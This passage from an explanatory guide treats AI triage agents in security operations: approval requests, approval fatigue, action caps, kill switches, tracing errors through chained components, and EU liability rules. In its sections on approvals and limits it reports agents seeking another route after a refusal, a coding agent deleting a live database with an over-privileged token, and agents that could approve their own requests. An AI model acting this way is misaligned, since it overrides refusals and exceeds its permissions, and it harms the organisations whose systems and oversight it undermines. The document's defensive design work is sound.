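Requiring an analyst's approval is safest when an analyst is available and a mistake would affect many people. Suppose a physical server running Microsoft's Hyper-V hosts twelve virtual servers, including an ordering system that 300 people use. Isolating the physical server cuts off all twelve. At 11 a.m. the agent finds an unfamiliar remote-control program and puts the chance of an attack at 30%. If a mistaken isolation lasts half an hour, it wastes 150 hours of work, so acting at once would waste an average of 0.7 × 150 = 105 hours. An analyst can ring the server team and decide within three minutes. If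 that delay adds 10 hours of repair in a real attack, waiting would add an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours.

On a single laptop, waiting for approval can easily lose more time than acting at once. Microsoft describes an attack at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which malicious code ran on a workstation and tried to download more code from the attacker's server. Defender isolated the machine 128 seconds after the first detection. Waiting another ten minutes for an analyst's approval would have given the attacker almost six times as long. The earlier estimates were that isolating a laptop by mistake loses 2 hours and a head start on an attack saves 20. If the chance of an attack is 50%, waiting loses 10 hours on average and acting loses 1. However, Microsoft sells Defender and chose the case, and nobody can know what the attacker would have done with ten more minutes.

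A veto period works only if somebody is watching. During the day, an agent might announce that it will block an address in ten minutes, and an analyst who recognises the address as a supplier's website can stop it. At night nobody reads the announcement, so the block goes ahead without human review and the delay only gives an attacker ten more minutes.

An expiry time on an agent's action limits the harm from a mistake that nobody notices. If the agent isolates a laptop at 2 a.m. and the isolation lapses at 8, a wrong verdict may do no harm, because the owner was asleep. But if the verdict was right and nobody has confirmed it, the attacker regains access to the machine at 8. The system should therefore page the on-call analyst when the agent acts and again well before the expiry. The timer also has to run outside the agent, or the machine will stay isolated indefinitely if the agent crashes.

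Microsoft's automatic isolation, in preview for workstations as of May 2026, expires in this way. Defender can also "contain" a user by blocking the account's connections to protected machines, and it lifts the block within five days. Lifting it sooner requires the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in the system, which Microsoft advises reserving for emergencies. A SOC should find out before an incident whether its on-call analyst can reach someone with that role.

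Full automation is the fastest arrangement. The service described in Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* (2026) can end a user's sessions, cancel the tokens that keep them signed in and, in riskier cases, suspend the account until an analyst reviews it. Pondurance claims the service cuts the time from detection to containment by 90%. A customer would also want to know how many suspensions were mistaken.

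Microsoft says it keeps confidence in its automatic containment, by which it means precision, at 99% or higher, so at most one action in a hundred should be wrong. For a SOC with 200 automatic isolations a year, that would be at most two mistakes. The SOC could easily tolerate two mistakes months apart, but an average doesn't show whether mistakes are spread out or all happen on the same morning.

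### What an approval request must show

Many approval requests don't contain enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reported failures of agents that work with files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains.

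*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, so even a full description of the action may not be enough. For example, an agent might export an employee's mailbox as evidence and then send a file to an outside malware scanner. Each step is routine, but if the file is the mailbox, together they disclose the employee's private mail. An approval request therefore has to show what the agent has already done in the case.

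A request at the invented SOC might read:

For example, an agent might ask an analyst to approve isolating file server FS-02, which 200 people in finance use, for 30 minutes. The agent would report that a program began renaming about 90 files a minute at 14:06, but that the storage team had booked a file migration for 14:00, and would link to both records. It would explain that if isolation is a mistake, finance loses its files until someone releases the server, which takes about 5 minutes, and that if the decision is delayed, about 900 more files will be renamed every 10 minutes. It would also report that it had already disabled one employee's account at 14:04.

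An analyst who reads this knows to ring the storage team. A request containing only "Isolate FS-02? Ransomware suspected, confidence 0.94" would have left out the migration.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, supports the "if wrong" line. It suggests showing whether an action is recoverable and asking for extra confirmation when it isn't. It also reports that agents can look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. One interviewee who had refused several requests could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the intended limit. In a SOC, an agent that may not isolate a server might block the server's address at the firewall, with much the same effect. A refusal should therefore cover the outcome (cutting off FS-02) as well as the command.

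An approval should apply only to the exact action and target shown on the screen, and it should lapse after a few minutes. For example, an approval given at 14:10 shouldn't authorise an isolation at 16:00, after the storage team has explained the renamed files.

### How approval becomes a habit

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. The best measurements come from software development, where programming agents ask permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or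 more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on practice code that didn't belong to them, so they had little to lose. SOC analysts who know that a click will cut off the finance department would probably do better. But the decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it matters for a SOC because an outbreak on 60 laptops could produce 60 requests in an hour. One request that lists all 60 would get more attention, but a careless approval would then affect every laptop on the list.

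The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about relying on a tired person to catch what an automated check misses. The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of them.

In ordinary use, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove fatigue. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they look harder at a few larger decisions than at many small ones, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

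*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a different rate, with participants who relied on prompts approving 96 of 238 requests (40%) in which an agent was overstepping its task. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who relied on prompts, although only 16 people were in the policy group. A SOC that lets analysts write standing permissions should also test those permissions on bad requests.

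Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 file failures, users had let the agent act without asking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that in commercial agents, the only alternative to constant prompts is often a language-model reviewer that users have little or no control over. Tools that learn from past approvals may also treat an exhausted analyst's clicks as her preferences.

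A SOC can look for fatigue in its own records:

| Measure | Worrying result | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Median seconds per approval | 4 seconds for a request that takes 40 to read | The analyst had already studied the case |
| Share of requests refused | Falls from 12% to 1% in three months | The agent has improved |
| Planted bad requests refused | 11 of 20 | The planted requests were unusually hard to judge |

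The planted requests, like planted attacks, are the most informative measure. Approving one must never cause the action, so the system should change only the text on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment. If analysts refuse 17 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true refusal rate runs from about 62% to 97%, which is enough to tell an attentive team from one that approves everything. Breaking the results down by hour of the shift would show whether analysts refuse less often as they tire.

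### Outages without an attacker

Automated protection in Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, went badly wrong in April 2025. According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft found that it had been storing some users' sign-in tokens in its logs, where it normally keeps only metadata, and cancelled those tokens as a precaution. Between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, the cancellation set off false alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked.

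Administrators at various organisations reported mass lockouts. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, many of them blamed a new detector of leaked passwords, MACE Credential Revocation, partly because the affected accounts had passwords that weren't used anywhere else. The token error probably doesn't explain all the lockouts. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) is a first-hand account by an administrator who lost access on the Saturday, a day before Microsoft's window, and found that the detector had appeared in his organisation's system at 05:00 that morning.

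No AI agent was involved, but an agent with permission to disable accounts would have received the same false alerts from a source it had good reason to trust. Good results in earlier tests would not have protected the SOC. Locking out an administrator is especially worrying because that person may be needed to reverse the other lockouts. An organisation needs at least one emergency account that no automatic response can disable.

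Changes that people make in a hurry can do as much damage. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, were adjusting its firewall to guard against a newly found flaw. Cyber Daily reports that they also switched off an internal testing tool, a change that reached the whole network at once and triggered an old bug. According to Cloudflare (2025), the network failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. The company had suffered a longer outage less than three weeks earlier, and gave the name "Fail Small" to its plan for preventing further outages.

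Two further mistakes at Microsoft match rows in the table of actions. WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Defender's link checker classed ordinary Google links as malware and blocked people from their own searches. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* reports that a Defender update that spring quarantined two legitimate root certificates, which computers use to decide what software and websites to trust. A later update restored them. The article also describes a justified block that caused problems. Microsoft barred a driver with a serious security flaw, and several backup products that relied on it began to fail. An agent can therefore reach a correct verdict and still cause an outage if it doesn't know what depends on the thing it blocks.

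### Limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement

Instructions to an agent are a weak limit. The founder of PocketOS, a car-rental software firm, said that a programming agent working on a routine task in a test environment deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. It used an access token that could delete live data. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the hosting company, Railway, gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website but no time to undo one made through its API, the interface that programs use. Railway recovered the data and added the same delay to the API. A SOC should check that the undo periods its analysts see on screen also apply to its agents' actions.

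Each agent needs its own account, with only the permissions its task requires. A triage agent can use a read-only account for investigation and a second account for the few actions it may take. If the second account has no permission to isolate servers, the agent can't isolate one, whatever verdict it reaches. An agent's permissions should not depend on what it reads, because logs and emails can contain text written by attackers.

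A program separate from the agent should hold the credentials and decide whether each request goes ahead. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order: reject anything on the prohibited list, allow anything on the low-risk list, and send the rest to a person.

The same program can cap the number of actions. Suppose the invented SOC allows five automatic laptop isolations an hour, after which the program pauses and pages someone. A faulty update that makes 400 laptops look infected would then waste about 10 hours of work in the first hour instead of 800. The cap would slow the response to a real outbreak, so the on-call analyst needs a quick way to raise it. The cap should count the actions of all agents and playbooks together, or five agents could isolate 25 laptops an hour.

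Vendors' own rate limits don't contain an agent's mistakes. Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API* accepts up to 1,500 calls an hour, which is far too many for that purpose. The limit can also slow the recovery, because releasing 5,000 machines would take at least three hours.

The SOC also has to decide which systems automatic actions must never affect, such as the emergency account, the phone system and the SIEM. Microsoft lets customers exclude assets from its automatic responses but advises against it, because an attacker on an excluded machine can continue undisturbed. The SOC should therefore keep its list of exclusions short and give each one an owner and a review date. For most of its important servers, a milder action or quick human approval is better than an exclusion.

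For each action, the log should record the agent and its version, the target, the evidence, the approver if there was one, and the result. As with the search log in a case file, a program should write the entries, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them.

Last, someone must be able to stop the agent. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product that lets an administrator halt an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut its network access. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three American agencies listed ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to recovery.

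A SOC can use a drill to test how it stops an agent. It starts the agent on a batch of test machines, orders it to stop, and measures the time from that order to the agent's last action. The drill should include a machine that is switched off, because stopping the agent may not cancel an isolation still pending in Defender. The team also needs to practise working without the agent, since thousands of alerts will keep arriving while it is down.

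### When the agent uses an analyst's session

Some agents have no account of their own. They work in a browser where an analyst has already signed in, and click the same buttons she would. This is quick to set up and may be the only option for an old console without an API.

When an agent works through an analyst's session, the console records everything under her name. If the log shows that she disabled the payroll account at 15:42, she may have done it herself, approved it, or not been involved at all. The agent also inherits all her permissions, including any that the SOC deliberately withheld from it. If approval requests appear in the same session, the agent may be able to approve its own.

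The best remedy is a separate login for the agent, with a restricted role and its own virtual machine. If the console makes this impossible, the program that drives the agent can log every click, and investigators can match that log to the console's by time. The match is reliable only if the clocks agree and the analyst stays out of the session while the agent is working. Approval requests should go to a device the agent can't operate, such as the analyst's phone. Even with these precautions, the invented SOC would let an agent in a borrowed session look things up but not change anything.

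## Tracing errors through several automated components

Other software at the invented SOC controls which alerts reach the agent and what happens to its verdicts, so when the SOC misses an attack, the error may have started in the agent or in the software around it.

### What each component passes on

Suppose the SOC's chain has six components. A detection rule raises an alert. A machine-learning score suppresses the alerts that look like noise. The triage agent investigates the rest, and a reviewing model confirms or changes its verdict. A SOAR playbook then acts on the result, and the ticket records it.

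| Component | What it passes on | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rule | Account, address, time and a severity | All activity that matched no rule |
| Machine-learning score | Alerts that score 0.30 or more, marked "low", "medium" or "high" | The score itself, and every alert below 0.30 |
| Triage agent | A verdict, a confidence level and a summary | Raw records, and explanations it considered and dropped |
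| Reviewing model | "Harmless" or "attack" | The agent's confidence and any disagreement |
| SOAR playbook | A command to close the ticket or page someone | Everything except the one word it reads |
| Ticket | A status and a short note | Most of the reasons for the status |

Information about uncertainty is quickly lost when components pass on only a label. The agent may be 55% or 99% confident that an alert is harmless, but the playbook receives "harmless" in both cases and closes the ticket. A label can also be mistaken for new evidence. If an alert is rated "low" because it scored 0.31, the agent may cite that rating as a reason to close the alert. The reviewing model may then cite both the rating and the agent's verdict, so that one weak guess looks like three separate opinions. Passing the number along with the label, and naming the component that produced it, prevents some of these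 errors.

### Losses that multiply

Suppose the rules raise an alert for 90% of attacks, the score keeps 97% of those, the agent escalates 97% of what it receives, and the reviewing model upholds 95% of those escalations. The share of attacks that reaches a person is

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80.

Of 1,000 attacks, the rules lose 100, the score 27, the agent 26 and the reviewing model 42. Each component looks good by itself, so a report on only one of them would not show that the chain loses about a fifth of all attacks. The invented SOC's 10 attack-related alerts a day come from attacks the rules have already detected. The agent alone would miss 0.3 of these alerts a day, but the three later components together miss about 1.1.

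The total also shows where to spend money. A perfect agent would raise it from 80% to 83%, while halving the rules' misses would raise it to 85%.

Multiplying the rates gives the correct total only if each rate was measured on the attacks that the earlier components passed on. If four teams each measured their own component on the same full set of attacks, the total could be as low as 79%, if no two components lose the same attack, or as high as 90%, if the later components lose only attacks that the rules have already lost. The SOC can measure the total directly by running staged attacks through all the components and counting how many lead a person to open a case.

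The rates also depend on the kind of attack. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied a fast model that screens web requests and sends suspicious ones to a slower stage. No later stage examines the requests it closes. They trained several detectors, leaving out one family of attacks at a time. One detector, built on the small language model ModernBERT, was trained without examples of path traversal, in which an attacker edits a file path to reach files outside a website's folder. Across ten training runs, it escalated only 50% to 81% of these attacks when allowed to escalate 5% of harmless requests. After training on path traversal, it escalated nearly all of them.

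The detector also gave 37% to 60% of the unfamiliar attacks a probability below 0.05 of being attacks, so a rule that passes on only doubtful cases would have missed them. If the scoring step in the invented SOC kept 65% of a new kind of attack instead of 97%, the whole chain would keep 54%. Two commercial models that received no such training, Jev and Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of every attack family within the same limit, but they may have seen these public attacks during their original training.

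### When a second model is not a second opinion

The 80% leaves out any attacks that the reviewing model catches after the agent has closed their alerts. If the agent misses 0.3 attacks a day and the reviewer misses 5% of attacks, independently of the agent, one attack would get past both every 67 days on average. If the reviewer instead misses half of the attacks that the agent misses, one would get past both about every week.

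In ALERT-BENCH, as mentioned earlier, all five methods missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, against about 9 if their errors had been unrelated. The 9 comes from multiplying their miss rates:

225 × 0.404 × 0.511 × 0.516 × 0.542 × 0.702 ≈ 9.

The same calculation for correct verdicts predicts that about 4 attacks would be caught by all five methods. Tsegai and colleagues report 32, so the methods tended to succeed and fail on the same attacks.

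All five used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools, which probably explains part of the overlap. Some alerts were also harder than others. Scans of a WordPress website accounted for 20 of the 26, and two of the 26 had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and process number. The comparison can't separate these causes.

A reviewer can have the same model, context and evidence as the agent. If the reviewer reads the agent's full reasoning, it may adopt the same assumptions, so AIDA hides that reasoning from its Adversary. Even a reviewer with a different model and a fresh context can't see records the agent never fetched, so it has to run its own searches to be useful.

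Research outside security suggests that different models often make the same errors, which limits the benefit of changing the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

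In triage, two wrong verdicts on the same alert always match, so this measure doesn't carry over directly. Whether models go wrong on the same cases matters more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested this with 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

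Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. This is a reason to send disagreements to a person instead of letting the majority close the alert.

Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. If the SOC measures the agent's accuracy by how often the reviewing model agrees with it, the result will probably be too high.

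### How one wrong closure hides later alerts

Closed alerts often influence later decisions. Suppose an intruder signs in from a server rented from a hosting company. The agent closes the resulting alert and saves a false note to its memory that this company hosts the staff VPN. Over the next weeks, it closes 20 more alerts because of the note. The SOC then retrains its alert-scoring model on recent closures, including these 21, which are all labelled harmless because of the same mistake. The model begins to suppress similar sign-ins, so the agent no longer receives them.

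Systems that learn from people have the same weakness. Wei and colleagues describe AACT, the alert-prioritising system, as closing harmless alerts automatically by imitating analysts' actions. It can therefore learn the analysts' mistakes as well as their good judgement.

A closure can also become an exclusion in a detection rule, like the exceptions customers set for the 3CX app. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The paper suggests that exclusions last because people usually review a rule when it keeps firing, and an exclusion stops it from firing.

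An exclusion's age doesn't prove that it hides attacks, but many exclusions are easy to exploit. Of those based on file paths, 64.1% would apply to any program with the right name or location, which an intruder could arrange without special privileges. Maintainers seemed no quicker to withdraw an exclusion when its rule was the only one covering a technique, though there were only 71 such exclusions. These rules come from a public project, and a SOC's own rules may receive more or less attention.

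*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* says that the field still lacks an auditable way to feed verdicts back into detection without creating blind spots. Until there is one, a SOC can train only on verdicts that a person has checked, link every memory note to the case it came from, and let notes expire, as exceptions should. It can also send the agent a random 1% of the alerts that the score suppresses, with the score hidden. If someone later overturns a closure, the links show which notes, training examples and exclusions came from it.

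### Triage criteria that change: REFINE

Even a correct closure can become a bad guide to later alerts, because what counts as harmless changes. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tests a way to keep an agent up to date. The agent follows a document, called a skill, that sets out how to judge one type of alert. A language model drafts the skill from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them, then revises it based on the agent's errors. REFINE releases a skill only if the agent catches every threat among those 100 alerts. If no version passes this test, the alerts go to people.

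They took four types of alert from a large company's working SOC and ran the agent on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model. For each type, they tested the skill on 150 alerts from a strictly later period. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Alert type | Accuracy on the earlier alerts | Accuracy on the later alerts | Threats in the later alerts | Recall on the later alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
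| Phishing emails | 78.0% | 63.0% | 66 | 100% |
| Suspicious programs | 76.3% | 77.7% | 60 | 80.7% |
| Access to stored Windows credentials | 90.7% | 53.7% | 19 | 100% |
| Traffic to an attacker's server | 99.0% | 98.3% | 5 | 100% |

For suspicious programs, the agent missed about 12 of the 60 later threats, though it had caught all the earlier ones. Two other methods of revising an agent's instructions had lower recall, at 49% and 58%.

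The credential alerts show how criteria go out of date. Nearly all came from the same detection rule in both periods, but 87.7% of the later harmless alerts involved programs that had not appeared in the first 100, such as new security tools and staff software. The agent correctly dismissed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones. It caught every threat, so the drop in accuracy only added work for analysts. This is better than missing attacks, but a SOC that can't keep up with the extra cases may start to miss attacks in its queue.

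The perfect recall figures are weak evidence that an agent rarely misses threats. An agent that misses 45% of threats would still catch all of a set of five about one time in 20. The labels also come from the analysts' everyday decisions, so a threat that the agent missed doesn't count as a miss if the analysts dismissed it too.

Chen and colleagues propose rebuilding the skill from recent alerts when accuracy drops significantly or when a sample of closed alerts includes a missed threat. At the invented SOC's miss rate, a random sample would include a missed threat only about once every 110 days. If the recent alerts include some that the agent closed and nobody checked, rebuilding the skill could also teach the agent to repeat its own mistakes.

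### Changes that nobody notices

REFINE assumes in its tests that the agent's tools work and return accurate results. In a real SOC, one component can change without notice while the others keep running.

A vendor may update the model, and a customer may be unable to tell from its name. Kisielewicz and colleagues, for example, list a version number for Jev but only a model name for the Cloudflare-hosted Clef. Jev's answers also vary without an update. When the researchers resubmitted attacks that Jev had missed, it escalated them in 60% of its answers. Running a fixed set of staged attacks every night, several times each, would reveal a large change.

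If a software update renames the field "source_ip" to "client_ip", a search for the old name may return no records without causing an error. Labels can change too. In April 2026, SigmaHQ retagged its rules to match a new version of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. In that version, the category "Defense Evasion" became "Stealth". A playbook that pages someone for every alert tagged "defense-evasion" would no longer page anyone for alerts from the retagged rules.

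The logs themselves can stop arriving, as when Microsoft lost part of its customers' security logs in September 2024. According to the review quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a fix to the log collection service triggered a bug in an internal monitoring agent (not an AI agent) late on 2 September. TechRadar's *Microsoft says it has lost 'weeks' worth of security logs* reports that the fault lasted until 19 September and affected products including the sign-in service Entra and the SIEM Sentinel. A Microsoft executive told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had mitigated the problem by rolling back a service change.

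During those weeks, a search could have run correctly and found nothing because the record never arrived. AIDA's ledger separates failed searches from empty ones, but it would have listed this one as empty. To catch such gaps, a SOC can have a script sign in to a test account every ten minutes and raise an alarm if the SIEM doesn't show the sign-in. The SOC can also compare the hourly number of records from each source with the number from the same hour last week.

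### Tracing one missed attack

Suppose a supplier tells the invented organisation that someone sent a forged invoice from a payroll clerk's mailbox. The SOC finds that the agent closed an alert about the clerk's account eight days earlier, and reconstructs the chain of events from its records. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Component | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Sept, 16:40 | Agent's memory | Saves the false note that a hosting company runs the staff VPN |
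| 14 Sept, 10:20 | Mail log connector | An update renames the field that records new forwarding rules |
| 17 Sept, 03:10 | Detection rule | Raises an alert about a sign-in from a new country |
| 17 Sept, 03:10 | Machine-learning score | Scores it 0.34 and passes it on as "low" |
| 17 Sept, 03:13 | None | The intruder starts forwarding the clerk's mail to an outside address |
| 17 Sept, 03:15 | Triage agent | Finds an unfamiliar laptop and an address at the hosting company |
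| 17 Sept, 03:16 | Triage agent | Searches for forwarding rules under the old field name and gets 0 records |
| 17 Sept, 03:16 | Triage agent | Cites the note and returns "harmless", with 0.72 confidence |
| 17 Sept, 03:17 | Reviewing model | Reads only the agent's summary and confirms the verdict |
| 17 Sept, 03:17 | SOAR playbook | Closes the ticket |
| 25 Sept, 14:05 | None | The supplier reports the invoice |

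The investigator then looks for the first component that had enough information to escalate. The rule detected only that the country was new, and the scoring step correctly passed the alert on. By 03:15 the agent had found an unfamiliar laptop, an address at a hosting company and no reliable evidence of a harmless cause. The SOC requires positive evidence of a harmless cause before closing an alert, so the agent should have escalated. The investigator has to judge this by the information available to the agent at the time, which did not include the supplier's report.

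The reviewing model was the last component that could have stopped the error. It had the authority to change the verdict, but the SOC had given it only a summary. The playbook ran later, but it could only act on the verdict "harmless". The agent needs a stricter test before it closes an alert, and the reviewing model needs access to the records.

Research on failures in multi-agent systems makes a similar distinction. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, which here is the agent's step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Here that is the step at 03:17, because the reviewing model could still have reversed the verdict. Two investigators who agree on every fact could therefore name different components, so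 they should state in their report which definition they used.

A language model can help find the error in a long log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes three methods: give the model the whole log at once, show it one step at a time, or have it repeatedly choose the half that contains the error. An analyst should check the answer, because the model may name the right agent but the wrong step, leaving it unclear whether to repair the agent's search or its memory.

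The investigator can test the suspected causes by rerunning the alert, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the agent escalates it in 1 of 10 runs with nothing changed, in 6 of 10 without the false note, and in all 10 with the field name corrected. Both faults then contributed, and the broken search probably mattered more. Ten runs are enough to show a difference this large, but not a small one.

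The SOC should also reopen every other alert closed since 14 September using the broken search, and every other alert closed since 2 September with the note cited, because the same faults may have hidden another intruder.

### The records a trace needs

The reconstruction works only if each component saved what it did at the time. Rerunning the alert can't replace those records, because the vendor may have changed the model, and even an unchanged model may give a different answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* gives each step a record of its input, its output, the agent that acted and the step number. A SOC needs somewhat more:

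| Record | What it shows in the payroll case |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and settings, with the date if the vendor gives no version | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
| Version of the prompt and of any skill document | Which instructions the agent had at 03:15 |
| Exact searches, with time windows and results | That the agent used the old field name |
| Complete output of each component, including scores before they became labels | That "low" stood for 0.34 |
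| Memory notes and training examples, with the case each came from | That nobody had checked the VPN note |
| Changes to rules, exclusions, thresholds and connectors, with the person, time and reason | Who renamed the field, and when |

All records of a case should carry the same case number and use the same time zone. Version control software can track changes to rules and prompts. For example, the change history of the SigmaHQ rule repository shows that in December 2022 a maintainer excluded some activity from a rule about deleted system tasks because Microsoft Defender upgrades kept triggering it.

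A date written inside the rule is less reliable. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran show a November 2021 change that added one Windows program to the exclusions in a rule about password theft. The maintainer did not update the rule's "modified" date, so an investigator relying on it would have missed the change.

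## Who answers for a missed or mishandled alert

Tracing an error shows which component failed and when, but not whose job it was to prevent the failure, who must report it to the authorities, who pays for the damage, or who deserves blame. These can be four different parties.

Take an invented private hospital in the EU, owned by an American company listed in New York. A managed provider watches the hospital's network with an agent that it built on another company's model. In March, an analyst at the provider approved a rule that lets the agent close alerts about a remote-support program, because the hospital's IT team used that program every day. In June the IT team switched to a different program and didn't tell the provider. One week in late September, an intruder used the old one:

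| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 02:10 | The intruder connects to a ward computer, and the agent applies the rule and closes the alert |
| Tuesday 23:40 | The agent escalates a large upload from the records server as suspected theft, rated "medium" |
| Wednesday 08:20 | An analyst at the provider opens the case |
| Wednesday 10:00 | She confirms that patient records have left the network |
| Wednesday 10:30 | The provider phones the hospital |
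| Wednesday 11:00 | The hospital shuts down its appointment system for two days and cancels 60 operations |

An analyst who read the Monday alert would have had nearly two days to stop the theft.

### Who had the task

The contract required the provider to monitor the network, and the provider's procedures assigned one analyst to approve rules for closing alerts. The agent closed the alert, but software can't hold a duty, so the company that runs it has to answer for its closures. The hospital's IT team knew about the change of program, but the contract didn't require it to tell anyone, and nobody was assigned to check whether the rule still made sense.

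An investigator who decides in October that the analyst should have rechecked her rule is holding her to a task nobody had assigned her. The provider's SOC manager is responsible for the omission, because the manager let people create closing rules with no owner or expiry date.

A hospital that uses a supplier still keeps some duties itself. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large hospitals. Article 20 requires the management body to approve the hospital's security measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. National law must also make it possible to hold the management body liable for infringements. The article doesn't mention AI, but directors who don't know that an agent closes most alerts without a person reading them would struggle to show that they oversee the monitoring.

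### Why the AI Act probably doesn't cover the agent

The EU's AI Act splits human oversight of high-risk systems between the developer and the deployer. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it while it is running. The deployer is a body using an AI system "under its authority", in the Act's words as quoted by VDE, a German technical association. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months.

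These rules would be useful for a SOC, but they apply only to high-risk systems. One way a system can be high-risk is by appearing on a list of uses that includes safety components of critical infrastructure. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* says that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* applies this to an AI system that monitors an energy grid's networks and alerts security staff, and classes it as not high-risk. The infrastructure list covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospitals.

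The Commission's example comes from draft guidelines and describes a system that only raises alerts and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. An agent that can disconnect machines is less clearly harmless. Under the definition in force since July 2026, a component can also count as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health or property. An agent could endanger a patient's health by wrongly disconnecting a computer that runs bedside equipment.

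Even so, such an agent would rarely meet the conditions of the second route, which covers regulated products. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* says that the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that the product must need an outside assessment. A SOC agent bought separately is not part of a medical device such as a ventilator, but one built into a connected device might qualify. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that an earlier Commission document classed AI security components in connected devices as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, warns that a system outside the infrastructure category can still be high-risk by another route. The Act's list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so an agent that also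 scores employees' behaviour to find disloyal insiders might be high-risk, though this is an inference from the list.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the obligations for systems that do count as high-risk from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates generally need not comply until their design changes significantly. The core duty did not change, since the consolidated text of 27 July in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* has the same wording on competence, training, authority and support.

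The Act requires every deployer, whatever the risk, to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. This duty applies to the hospital's provider, though since July the provider has not had to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. On this reading, nothing in the Act requires the provider to have a person check any of the agent's closures.

### Who must notify, and by when

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the hospital is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use patients' data. The provider is a "processor", which handles the data on the hospital's behalf. The hospital therefore has to report the theft even though the provider's agent missed the attack.

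| Rule | Who tells whom | What starts the clock | Deadline | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33, processor | Provider tells hospital | Provider becomes aware of the breach | Without undue delay | Wednesday, 30 minutes after confirmation |
| NIS2 Article 23, early warning | Hospital tells the national cyber authority | Hospital becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | Thursday 10:30 |
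| NIS2 Article 23, notification | The same | The same | 72 hours | Saturday 10:30 |
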